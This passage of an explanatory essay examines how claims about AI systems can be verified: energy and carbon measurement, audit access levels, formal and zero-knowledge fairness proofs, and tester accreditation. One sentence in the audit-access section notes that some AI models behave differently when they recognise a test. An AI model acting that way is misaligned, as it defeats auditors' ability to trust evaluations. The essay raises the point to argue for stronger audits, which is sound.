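The specification also lets the bank choose between the grid's average intensity and its marginal intensity, the intensity of the power plants that meet extra demand. On a mostly hydroelectric grid where gas plants meet that demand, the average might be 50 g and the marginal figure about 400 g. The bank could report either 35 g or 140 g for the same chatbot in the same building and follow the rules in both cases. A score is therefore not very informative unless readers know how it was calculated, and the specification does require the bank to disclose its method and boundary.

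### How accurate the instruments are

Many developers estimate electricity use with software instead of a meter. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) compares two popular software tools with a simple energy meter, a kind that can cost less than €10. Fischer plugged a workstation into the meter, pointed a camera at its display, and ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models.

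The ML Emissions Calculator multiplies running time by a fixed power figure for the processor. Its estimates ranged from about 40% too low to 40% too high. CodeCarbon reads the processors' own power figures while the model runs. Its estimates were consistently 20–30% too low because it leaves out parts such as the power supply and cooling.

If the bank only wants to compare two models on one machine, a consistent error does less harm than an erratic one. But a tool that assumes a fixed power draw can rank the models in the wrong order. If one model draws 500 watts for 10 seconds and another draws 250 watts for 12 seconds, they use 5,000 and 3,000 joules. A tool that assumes 300 watts for both will report 3,000 and 3,600. The largest draw Fischer observed was 534 watts, against an assumed 300.

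Both tools made much larger errors in joules, usually more than ten times larger, when the image models ran on the computer's main processor (CPU) instead of its GPU. Part of the increase is probably because a CPU needs more energy to do the same work. Fischer tested only one workstation, so his percentages may not apply to a data centre.

The sensors built into GPUs can also give misleading readings. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a manufacturer's figure of plus or minus 5% for NVIDIA's power readings. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) cites research on two common NVIDIA chips, the A100 and H100, whose sensors measure power during only about a quarter of the running time. Correcting for this changed the measured energy by 35% on average and by up to 65%. The two findings are compatible, since a sensor can be accurate when it takes a reading and still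 miss a burst of activity between readings. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relies mainly on the chip's running total of energy, because power readings averaged over a second are too coarse for short tasks.

Even a perfect GPU reading covers only part of the machine's energy use. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) reports that predicting whole-system energy from GPU readings gave an average error of between 28% and 44%, depending on the model. A tester who can open the server can do better with the set-up described in *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), which measures GPU, CPU, memory and whole-system power separately and checks one source of CPU readings against another. The power left after subtracting the parts from the total goes to fans, power conversion and other components.

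### What the published figures include

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed disclosure by a large provider. It reports measurements of the Google machines that served text prompts to the Gemini assistant in May 2025.

| Part of the system | Energy for the median prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 Wh |
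| CPU and memory | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and other data-centre overhead | 0.02 Wh |
| Total | 0.24 Wh |

Google could have reported 0.10 Wh if it had counted only the AI chips in its most efficient data centres. The broader figure it did report still leaves out training, users' devices and the internet connection between those devices and Google.

Leaving out training can greatly understate the energy used per request. Training GPT-3 took close to 1,300 megawatt-hours, according to the Green Software Foundation's *How do you measure AI's carbon footprint?*. Spread over a billion requests, that would add 1.3 Wh to each, several times what a Gemini prompt uses, but over 100 billion requests it would add only 0.013 Wh. Even a developer who meters the training run exactly can't know its share per request until the model is retired and the total number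 of requests is known.

Other companies' figures are hard to set beside Google's:

| Disclosure | Energy | Carbon | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.03 g | 0.26 mL |
| OpenAI, average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | Not given | 0.3 mL |
| Mistral, 400-token reply | Not given | 1.14 g | 45 mL |

OpenAI's figures come from a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who did not explain what they include. They are also averages, while Google's is a median. Google ranks its models by their average energy per prompt and reports the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. If 90 prompts in 100 used 0.24 Wh and the other ten used 5 Wh, the median would be 0.24 Wh, but the average would be 0.72 Wh. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would then give a total that was far too low. Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are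 AI companies disclosing?* gave Google's disclosure a B-, partly for giving too little detail about the median query, and faulted Mistral for leaving out total energy and total carbon.

Mistral's carbon figure is about 38 times Google's, but the two companies count electricity differently. Mistral uses the emissions of the local grid. Google credits itself with the clean energy it buys, which SCI does not allow. This lowers Google's 2024 emissions factor from 345 to 94 g per kWh. With the higher factor, a Gemini prompt would cause about 0.09 g of emissions instead of 0.03 g, including the same allowance for hardware. Mistral's figure would still be about 12 times as high. The remaining difference could reflect a less efficient model, a longer answer or a wider measurement boundary, but the two disclosures don't contain enough detail to tell which.

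The water figures differ even more. Google counts the water its data centres evaporate for cooling. Critics point out that this leaves out the water used by power stations, as *Google study directly measures electricity, water use and greenhouse emissions* explains. An earlier study that included this water estimated that a GPT-3 prompt uses 10 to 50 mL.

Energy figures also go out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used for the median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in one year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. A certificate based on that figure would have overstated the energy per prompt 33-fold by May 2025.

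### Stars for efficient models

A benchmark can remove some of these differences by running every model in the same way. Hugging Face's *AI Energy Score* runs each model on 1,000 queries using NVIDIA H100 GPUs, repeats the test ten times and averages the GPU energy. It then awards one to five stars. The test processes one query at a time, which makes the comparison fair but is inefficient. Large services process many queries together (batching), so the chips spend less time waiting. Fischer found that his image models used less energy per image in batches of 16 than in batches of four.

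Published figures can depend heavily on how energy is measured. Elsworth and colleagues compared two measurements of the open model Llama 3.1 70B and found about 580 prompts per kWh (1.7 Wh per prompt) in one and 3,600 (0.28 Wh per prompt) in the other. The ML.ENERGY (2026) leaderboard, whose benchmark uses more realistic batching, now covers reasoning models and the newer B200 chip as well as the H100.

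The stars need careful reading for other reasons:

- Text models compete only within their own size class, so a huge model can earn five stars while using far more energy than a small model with one.
- Hugging Face recalculates the stars about every six months, so a model can lose stars because its rivals improved.
- The instructions describe two different scales. One splits the range of energy use into five equal bands, and the other gives five stars to the most efficient 20% of models. If five models used 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 Wh, the first scale would give four of them five stars and the second would give only one of them five stars.
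- Developers of closed models run the test themselves, upload the logs and attest that they are accurate.

The choice of R also matters because models differ in how much they write per answer. Reasoning models typically write more, as AI World's *How output length shapes AI's energy footprint* (2025) explains. Suppose one chatbot answers in 200 tokens and uses 0.2 Wh, and another takes 2,000 tokens and 1 Wh. The second uses half as much energy per token but five times as much per answer. If the first often fails to solve the customer's problem, energy per solved problem would be a better measure than either, but the bank would then need a reliable way to judge the answers, with all the difficulties described earlier.

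### What EU law asks for

Providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU must document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" (Annex XI, reproduced in the European Union's *AI Act Documents*). A provider that doesn't know the figure can base an estimate on the computing resources used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The annex sets no maximum and doesn't specify whether the figure should cover training, everyday use or both.

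An estimate of energy use based on computing resources depends heavily on how busy the chips were. Suppose training took 10²⁵ operations on chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and draw 700 watts. The chips would have used about 4.9 gigawatt-hours if they ran at 40% of their top speed, or about 7.8 if they ran at 25% with the same power draw. A provider could submit either number in good faith, and neither includes the energy used for cooling.

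The law lets the Commission adopt detailed measurement rules to make the documentation "comparable and verifiable", according to myctrl.tools' *Article 53.5*. The Commission was still gathering views in spring 2026. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the responses will inform a measurement framework and a possible energy and emissions label for AI.

Industry has moved a little faster. In December 2025 the Green Software Foundation ratified a version of SCI for AI, with one score for the provider of a model and another for its user. It covers the whole life of a system, from preparing data to retirement. According to its *SCI for AI*, the foundation planned to submit the specification to ISO in the second quarter of 2026. The 2025 edition of AI Verify's framework came out before the specification was ready, but IMDA took part in the workshops, so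 a later edition could easily adopt the method.

### A meter reading is not a verdict

Energy use is easier to verify than fairness, mainly because people agree on what it is. A kilowatt-hour is the same in Singapore and Amsterdam, and a tester can count it without knowing any customer's race or gender. The readings for a server's parts have to add up to the reading for the whole. If two instruments disagree, a tester can check both against a more accurate one, which is how Fischer could express CodeCarbon's error as a percentage. Nobody can measure a bias score's error this way, because no instrument shows how unfair a model really is. The advantage is greatest for electricity and shrinks as the tester adds grid factors and guesses about hardware.

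Suppose our bank has done all this properly and reports emissions of 140 g per 1,000 requests. Whether that makes the chatbot sustainable depends on what it is compared with. It might emit less than last year's version but more than a smaller model that answers customers just as well. The bank could also compare it with a call centre, if someone had measured the call centre's emissions.

Total energy use can also grow when the energy per request is low. If the energy per request fell by a factor of 33 while the number of requests grew 50-fold, total consumption would rise by about half. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) attributes AI's power use more to mass adoption than to the energy each query uses. SCI is defined as a rate, so a company can improve its score every year while its total emissions increase.

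The European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) sets out a common rating scheme for comparing data centres, which would help the bank choose where to run its chatbot. The scheme wouldn't settle how much electricity a chatbot should use. A government that wanted to set a limit would have to decide whether a model that reads cancer scans may use more than one that writes birthday poems.

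## How an outsider can verify a test result

Anyone who doubts the bank's electricity figure can plug in a second meter. A fairness figure is harder to check, because the model and the loan records are inside the bank. Suppose the bank publishes a gap of three percentage points between the true positive rates of women and men. A sceptical reader would want to confirm four things:

- The model that the bank tested is the one that decides on loans.
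- The test data suit that use, and the bank didn't pick them because they gave a flattering result.
- The software did the calculation correctly.
- Somebody else who repeated the test would get the same result.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. The bank might test version 4 of its model while its branches still run version 3, or test only loans from its wealthiest district. A result can also be repeatable without being correct, since two testers using the same faulty software will get the same wrong number. And nobody can repeat a correct calculation on a random sample of loans if the bank didn't record which loans it sampled.

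### What AI Verify's self-run report supports

The sample report from AI Verify Foundation, about a fictitious lender, does poorly on most of the list.

| What the reader wants to confirm | What the report offers | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the one in use | A filename, and answers about version control and deployment records | No |
| The data suit the use | A filename, and an answer about data quality | No |
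| The calculation is correct | Open-source software, but no counts behind the fairness figures | Partly |
| Someone else would get the same result | Nothing an outsider could use to rerun the test | Only if the company hands over its files |

A filename doesn't prove which model was tested, since a company can save a new model under an old name. The test file's name doesn't show how many loans the file contains, which years they cover or whom the company left out. The printed completion time, 12:03:62 PM, is impossible because a minute has only 60 seconds.

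The sample company answers "yes" to recording when and how it deployed each model, but "no" to linking results to the model that produced them. These answers are placeholders, but in a real report they would mean that the bank knew which models it had deployed but couldn't show which one had refused a particular applicant.

The open-source code is a strength because anyone can read the formulas and try them on other data. But a reader can't redo the company's calculation without the number of people in each cell of the confusion matrix. The report defines reproducibility partly as the ability of "an independent party to produce the same results given similar inputs". The repeatability check is narrower, because the company reruns its own model on the same input.

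Most of these gaps come from the way the company used the toolkit, which AI Verify Foundation designed for independent testers as well as for self-assessment. An auditor with the model, the data and the settings could rerun everything. The report could also print each group's confusion matrix and a hash of each file. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file does. With the hashes, an auditor could confirm that the files the bank handed over were the ones it had tested, but not that its branches used that model.

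### How much the auditor can see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access opens up the model's inner workings and lets the auditor retrain it, and grey-box access is anything in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers the data, code, documents and details of how the company uses the system. Applied to our bank, the levels work out roughly like this:

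| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Published report | Whether the figures are consistent with one another | Whether they describe the real system |
| Queries to the live system | How it treats invented applicants, such as two who differ only in gender | Error rates among real borrowers |
| Data and documents | Where the test loans came from, which loans the bank left out, and which model version its records give for each decision | Whether the records are accurate |
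| Full inspection | Whether the stored model gives the recorded answers, and how it uses each input | What the bank will change next month |

Casper and colleagues reported in early 2024 that the outside audits of leading AI models they knew of relied mainly on queries. They thought this was inadequate because auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and can't tell from queries alone whether an answer came from the model or from a filter placed in front of it. A system can also pass a statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased. They concluded that readers can't interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had, so every audit report should state it.

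*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of access in AI auditing, argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Queries provide evidence about the specific system, work on any type of model and carry less risk of exposing secrets. But the paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is too strong, because the auditor's queries may reach a test copy, and some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test.

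The two positions are compatible, since a minimum can be necessary without being sufficient. How much more an auditor needs depends on the system. A loan model with eight inputs is simple enough that queries reveal a great deal, but the auditor can't calculate error rates without repayment records. So for our bank, access to data probably matters more than access to the inside of the model. Inspecting the inside is more valuable for a chatbot with billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), because queries cover so little of what it can do.

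Later proposals tie the strength of an auditor's conclusion to access and time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance for the leading AI companies. The lowest involves a few weeks of queries to several versions of a system, plus some non-public information. The second takes months and adds partial internal access, samples of training and testing logs, and the ability to remove and examine safeguards. The third lasts several years and includes white-box access, more extensive continuous monitoring, and the authority to investigate anything of concern.

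Kim and colleagues penalize secrecy with the lowest of their four ratings, "Inadequate access to perform the evaluation". A system gets this rating if missing access prevents the auditor from rating even one part. A government could adopt this rule without setting any fairness threshold.

Companies reasonably worry that an inspection could leak their models, but there are practical ways to address this. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the auditor can run any analysis on a model but can't copy its parameters. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests having technical evaluators work in a clean room with no outside network and no way to export data, while general auditors see only policies and business records. Secure rooms and specialists cost money, and neither helps unless the auditor is competent and independent.

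### Proving fairness for every possible applicant

An auditor who can inspect a small model may be able to use formal verification to prove a claim about every applicant the model could judge. Suppose a lender scores applicants by multiplying their income band (1 to 5) by three, subtracting four points for a career break and adding one for being a man. It approves anyone with at least 8 points. The rule uses gender, but gender can change a decision only for someone who has exactly 7 points before gender is counted.

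| Points before the gender point | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No career break | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Career break | −1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

Nobody has 7 points, so the table proves that gender never changes a decision. If the lender raises the pass mark to 9, the proof fails, because in band 4 with a career break, a man scores 9 and gets the loan while a woman scores 8 and is refused.

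If the lender used exact income instead of bands, an applicant could always fall just short of the pass mark without the extra point. The auditor would have to prove a weaker claim, such as that gender doesn't change the decision for anyone more than a certain distance from the pass mark.

Neural networks have far too many possible inputs to list. A common type, the ReLU network, divides the possible applicants into regions and applies a simple linear rule in each, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. CROWN, a faster method than checking every region, draws straight lines above and below each bend or curve in the network's calculation to get guaranteed upper and lower limits on the output. If both limits are on the same side of the pass mark, the decision can't change. If they are on opposite sides, the result is inconclusive, because the limits may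 be too loose.

Proofs about gaps between groups also depend on who applies. No useful model has a small gap for every conceivable population, so the auditor has to describe the applicants, and the proof is relevant only as far as the description matches the real ones.

#### Cheaper proofs

AI is making formal proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. This kind of work used to take experts years. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small checking program rejects any invalid proof.

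Each of these proofs still needs an exact statement of what it proves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that the programs do not crash when they start from specified entry points, with inputs under 64 MB, in a modelled computing environment. Not crashing is easy to define, but someone must choose a metric, population and tolerance before anyone can prove that a system "treats women fairly", and using AI to write proofs faster does not make that choice correct.

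A more promising use would be to prove that a fairness toolkit calculates its results using its own formulas. Readers could then trust the calculations no matter who ran the test.

### Proving a result without showing the model

If the bank refuses to show anyone its model, it can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The procedure has four steps:

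1. **Commit.** The bank publishes a code calculated from the model's parameters and some random digits. The code reveals nothing about the parameters, but the bank can't later find different parameters that match it.
2. **Compute.** The bank calculates the fairness result on its own computers.
3. **Prove.** It creates a file, the proof, which shows that it applied the agreed formula to the committed parameters.
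4. **Check.** The customer's software checks the proof against the published code and the claimed result, without seeing the parameters.

The check works because the bank can encode its calculation as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at a million points at most. If the customer's software picks a point at random from 2⁶⁴ possibilities (about 18 quintillion), the chance that a false calculation matches the true one at that point is less than one in ten trillion. One random check is therefore almost as reliable as redoing the whole calculation. The bank masks the values it reveals so that the customer can't work out the parameters from them.

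#### FairProof

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) used this method to give each applicant a certificate. It states how far the applicant's other details could change without affecting the decision, whatever the value of the sensitive feature. The bank also proves that the decision came from the committed model.

The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers (of eight and two neurons, for example). On the German credit data, with foreign-worker status as the sensitive feature, producing a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average. The certificate was 43.5 KB and took seconds to check.

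The mathematics guarantees only that the bank followed the formula, and the formula seems to omit a necessary check. For each value of the sensitive feature, the paper's main algorithm measures how far the applicant is from the nearest point where the decision changes. It then reports the smallest distance, but it doesn't compare the decisions across those values. A model that approved every man and refused every woman would never change its decision within either group, so both distances would be enormous and the certificate would look excellent. Adding the comparison should be easy, but the customer's software would not detect that it was missing.

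#### Larger models

Two successors handle much larger models. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves a score for fairness between groups. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, which puts CROWN inside a zero-knowledge proof.

| System | Largest model reported | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof (2024) | About 100 parameters | About a minute per applicant (German credit data) | Seconds | 43.5 KB (German credit data) |
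| FairZK (2025) | 47 million parameters | 5.7 minutes | 16 seconds | 1.2 GB |
| PANDA (2026) | 2.9 million parameters | 3.8 to 5.6 minutes | 10 to 14 seconds | 17 to 32 MB |

PANDA handles much larger networks than FairProof, but the two systems prove different things. PANDA's largest networks recognise handwritten digits, and its proofs show that small changes to an image don't change the network's answer. Its only fairness test covered one case on one of FairProof's tiny networks, and took 35 seconds, about half as long as FairProof. PANDA's timings come from a version without the components that keep the model secret, which Zhong and colleagues expect to slow it by only a small constant factor.

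Secrecy makes verification much slower. On one 2.9-million-parameter network, ordinary CROWN took 0.44 seconds, while PANDA took 226 seconds to produce its proof. An auditor in a clean room could therefore do the same verification about 500 times faster.

FairZK is closer to a government's bias check, because its score is an upper limit on the gap between two groups' average predictions. For a logistic regression with one input, the score is:

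Score = 0.25 × |w × δ| + 0.5 × |w| × Δ

Here w is the input's weight in the model, δ is the difference between the groups' averages, and Δ is the furthest anyone is from their own group's average. With w = 2, δ = 0.1 and Δ = 3, the first part is 0.05 and the second is 3. The score of 3.05 proves that the gap is at most 305 percentage points. No gap can exceed 100 points, so this bound doesn't narrow the range of possible gaps.

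The same problem affects every fairness score in the paper's comparison of models, since all are above 1. In two neural networks trained on census data, the measured gap fell from 9.5 points to 0.7, but the score fell only from 57.0 to 54.8. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are loose and suggest comparing scores with reference values for models of the same design. Until somebody finds tighter limits, a regulator shouldn't accept such a score as proof that a gap is small.

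#### What the cryptography assumes

These proofs give strong assurance that the bank calculated correctly, and anybody can check the same file and get the same answer. They give less assurance about which model the bank uses. FairProof addresses this by proving each decision, but FairZK's experiments cover only the fairness score, so a bank using FairZK would need a further proof for each loan.

The data are a bigger problem. FairZK relies on summary statistics about applicants, such as census figures, but a bank's customers may differ from the national population. The bank can instead prove that it calculated the statistics correctly from a private dataset. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes ZKAudit, another system that proves properties of training data without revealing the data. Somebody still has to judge whether the dataset represents the bank's customers.

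The systems also have technical drawbacks. All three reveal the network's general design. FairZK and PANDA round numbers, which shifted the calculated limit by 12.6% in PANDA's fairness test. CROWN is sometimes inconclusive, so a bank that fails to produce a PANDA proof may still have built a fair model.

### Secret tests, random samples and later checks

A regulator can keep its own secret test set so that the bank doesn't choose the data. If the bank has never seen the cases, it can't have adjusted its model to them, and the regulator can use them again for other banks. Secrecy also reduces the risk that test questions leak into a chatbot's training data.

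To run a test that banks can't see, the regulator has to collect records of loans with known outcomes, protect the borrowers' privacy and replace cases as lending changes. A test set that combines several banks' customers may not represent any one bank's customers well. Banks also can't look for mistakes in a hidden test, so an independent reviewer should check it.

Special hardware can keep both the test and the model secret. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the auditor and the company load the test and the model into a protected area of a computer. The machine runs the test and signs the result, and users can later confirm that they are using the tested model. The researchers built a prototype and tested it on the language model Llama 3.1. Users must trust the hardware and its maker, but the method doesn't need a new proof technique for every kind of test.

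To check whether the bank uses the tested model, the regulator can pick past decisions at random and run the model on the same applications. If 1% of the bank's recorded decisions differ from the model's, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. The number of checks needed is almost the same whether the bank made 20,000 decisions or 20 million.

*OATH* (2024) combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. Zhang and colleagues note that this cuts the number of decisions to prove from a million to 7,600. They timed a batch of that size at about a second for a logistic regression like our bank's, but cite an estimate of 115 days for a neural network with 42.5 million parameters. With any method, the bank has to store every application and decision, which creates a privacy risk. The regulator also needs to check that these records are complete, perhaps by comparing them with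 the letters customers received.

A test before release can't show what happens afterwards. The bias in Amsterdam's welfare model, for example, reversed during the pilot. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, recommends that developers remain responsible for proving their claims throughout a system's life. AI Verify's checklist includes monitoring after release, but AI Verify Foundation's accreditation assessments of testing firms don't cover later updates or ongoing monitoring.

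A bank can compare approval rates every morning, but it can't calculate true positive rates until it knows who repaid, which may take years. Missed payments in the first six months would give an earlier warning, although they measure something slightly different.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If the bank tests for a gap every month with a 95% margin of error, and each month's applicants are a fresh sample, a model with no gap has a 46% chance of triggering at least one alarm in a year. The bank can widen the margin to reduce false alarms, but it will then take longer to notice a model that has begun to treat women worse.

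## Who certifies, and what a certificate covers

Suppose an outside firm tests our bank's chatbot and finds that 197 of 200 answers are safe. Customers can rely on that result only if they trust the firm, and most will never have heard of it. On 14 October 2026, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched its AI Tester Accreditation Programme to vouch for such firms. AsiaOne lists the first five accredited firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. According to Singapore's economic development agency (EDB, 2026), businesses had struggled to identify capable testers because there was no clear definition of a qualified one.

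### Accrediting the tester

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out five criteria:

| Criterion | What the firm has to show |
|---|---|
| Technical | It can carry out the tests it offers, judged against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit |
| Good standing | It has a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore |
| Financials | It is financially sustainable |
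| Operations | It has the staff and systems to do the work |
| Business scope | The services it advertises match what it can do |

Only the first criterion directly concerns the quality of the testing. The commitment to do business in Singapore probably helps the country's economy more than the bank's customers. The financial check is indirectly relevant, because a firm about to run out of money can't easily afford to upset a client.

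Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which the firm has to apply again. It covers only particular kinds of test. The scheme is meant for firms that test generative AI, so it could help the bank find a tester for its chatbot, but not for its loan model.

In its notice, the foundation describes accreditation as "not a guarantee or certification that AI systems are completely safe". A tester's assessment covers an agreed set of risks at one point in time. It leaves out later changes, differences in how a company deploys the system, and problems that arise when the system connects to other software.

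If the bank switches its chatbot to a cheaper language model a month after the test, it can still truthfully write "tested by an accredited firm" on its website, even though no outsider has tested the new version.

### Overlapping roles in Singapore

The organisations behind the scheme are closely connected. The AI Verify Foundation is a subsidiary of the regulator, IMDA, and lists both IMDA and Resaro among its premier members.

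| Organisation | Roles |
|---|---|
| IMDA | Regulates the sector, co-wrote the testing framework, wrote the Starter Kit, owns the foundation and is a premier member of it |
| AI Verify Foundation | Maintains the toolkit, accredits testers and may introduce them to customers |
| Resaro | Tests AI for clients, is a premier member of the foundation and holds its accreditation |
| Google, Microsoft, AWS and others | Are premier members and sell AI that accredited firms may have to test |

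Resaro also took part in the 2025 pilot on which IMDA based much of its Starter Kit, so it helped develop the guidance the foundation now uses to judge testers. This is not evidence of favouritism. There are few specialist testers, and a scheme that excluded everyone with ties to the foundation might have had nobody to accredit. But a rival firm rejected by the foundation would reasonably want to know who made the decision and whether any members had a say in it.

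The foundation's published criteria include no rules on conflicts of interest, either for its own decisions or for accredited firms. It may apply such rules privately. Publishing them would be easy and would bring the scheme closer to the international definition of accreditation, which covers impartiality as well as competence.

The foundation charges no fee for accreditation, so it earns nothing by approving a weak firm. The tester is more exposed to a conflict of interest because its client is normally the company whose system it tests.

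The bank can take advantage of this even if every tester is honest. Suppose its chatbot gives safe answers 94% of the time, and a tester passes any chatbot that gives at least 190 safe answers to 200 randomly chosen prompts (95%). The chatbot has a 34% chance of passing by luck. If the bank hires three firms, each with its own prompts, the chance that at least one passes it is 71%. The bank can then publish a passing report and withhold the others. Requiring companies to register each test before it starts would prevent this, and accredited firms could enforce the requirement.

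Singapore may go beyond voluntary tests in future. *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (CNA, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government was considering tighter protection for the riskiest uses. A few weeks earlier Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, had compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations cover everything from building aircraft to running airports. Teo expects AI to need something similar "in time to come", according to Lee (2026) in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. AI Verify is still far from that, because a bank can choose not to use it, while an airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers.

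### What the certificate is about

A customer who sees a badge on the bank's website may not notice whether it covers the firm that did the testing, the way the bank manages AI, or the loan model itself.

| Subject | Example | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A tester | Singapore's accreditation programme | The tester may never have examined this system |
| A management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | The bank may run a poor model in an orderly way |
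| A product | EU conformity assessment | The bank may have assessed its own model too generously |

#### Certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is a company's policies, responsibilities and routines, not software. The bank has to set objectives for its use of AI, assess the risks and the effects on people, check its own work, and correct what goes wrong. An outside certifier then checks whether it does this. Certificates of this type normally last three years, with a visit from the certifier at least once a year.

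The certifier needs supervision too. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, has been developing a scheme to accredit organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. The scheme uses ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers of management systems, which bars them from providing management-system consulting to the companies they certify. Singapore's published criteria lack this kind of conflict-of-interest rule.

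Suppose the bank sets a written limit of 15 percentage points on the gap between its true positive rates for women and men. It measures a gap of 10 points, records the result and discusses it at the annual review. The bank can be certified, because the standard contains no limit of its own on the gap. If the bank measured 20 points and did nothing, a good certifier would object that it had ignored its own rule. The certificate is useful evidence that somebody at the bank is paying attention, but it doesn't show a customer that the loan model is fair.

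The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report from an international working group, traces this problem to the purpose of the standards. Early drafts of management standards either left the meaning of "responsible" AI open or defined it in detail that might not match what society wants. The group argues that standards committees shouldn't settle such questions, and that governments must first decide what certificates are for. Otherwise buyers can't compare certificates. Several members came from companies that sell AI assurance or related services, so they had an interest in a larger market. But following their argument would restrain that market as much as promote it.

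#### The EU's conformity assessment

The EU's AI Act concerns the product. It classes systems that judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so our bank's loan model would have to meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, among other things. But the Act's "conformity assessment" doesn't always require an outsider to check the system.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
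|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring, exam marking and most other stand-alone uses | The provider itself |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition, where the provider has fully applied the official standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics without full use of such standards | An outside body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often an outside body |

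The outside bodies are called notified bodies, and national governments designate them. A bank that builds its own loan model doesn't need one. The bank checks its own quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the law's requirements, and confirms that the way it designed and monitors the model matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. In product safety, this is called a first-party declaration rather than a certificate. Unlike a careless answer in an AI Verify checklist, a false declaration has legal consequences.

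The Act also handles later changes better than Singapore's accreditation scheme does. If the bank substantially modifies its model, it must assess the model again. The bank first judges whether a change is substantial, but the authorities can disagree.

None of this applies to the loan model yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The date for stand-alone systems had been 2 August 2026. The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says that late standards and the slow creation of national conformity-assessment frameworks made compliance harder than expected.

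The delay in the standards affects the bank even though it assesses itself. A provider that follows the official standards can presume it meets the requirements they cover. Until the standards are ready, the bank has to work out for itself what counts as an adequate bias check.

The amendments do help with one practical problem, which is that the bank has no record of each customer's group. Providers of high-risk systems may, as an exception, use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards for people's rights. According to the preamble, the amending law extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. The bank may therefore use such data, but the law doesn't require customers to supply them.

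### British and American plans for outside assessors

The UK already has a sizeable industry selling checks on AI. Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies, worth about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, although independent third parties are a relatively small part of that total. The department considered three ways to raise quality, which ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) sets out with their drawbacks:

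| What to approve | Attraction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Individual assessors | Gives people a career path and shows clients who is qualified | Few courses exist, and the subject changes quickly |
| A process, such as a bias audit | Quickly makes methods more consistent | Costs may shut out small firms, and the rules may soon be out of date |
| The assessment firm | Checks competence, impartiality and consistency | Relies on standards that are still few and narrow |

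The British government chose to start with people. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it treated certified processes and accredited firms as longer-term goals. Singapore has started with firms. The British order seems slower but safer, since accrediting a firm means little if nobody has agreed what its staff should know. The drawback is that it gives little help to a bank looking for a tester this year.

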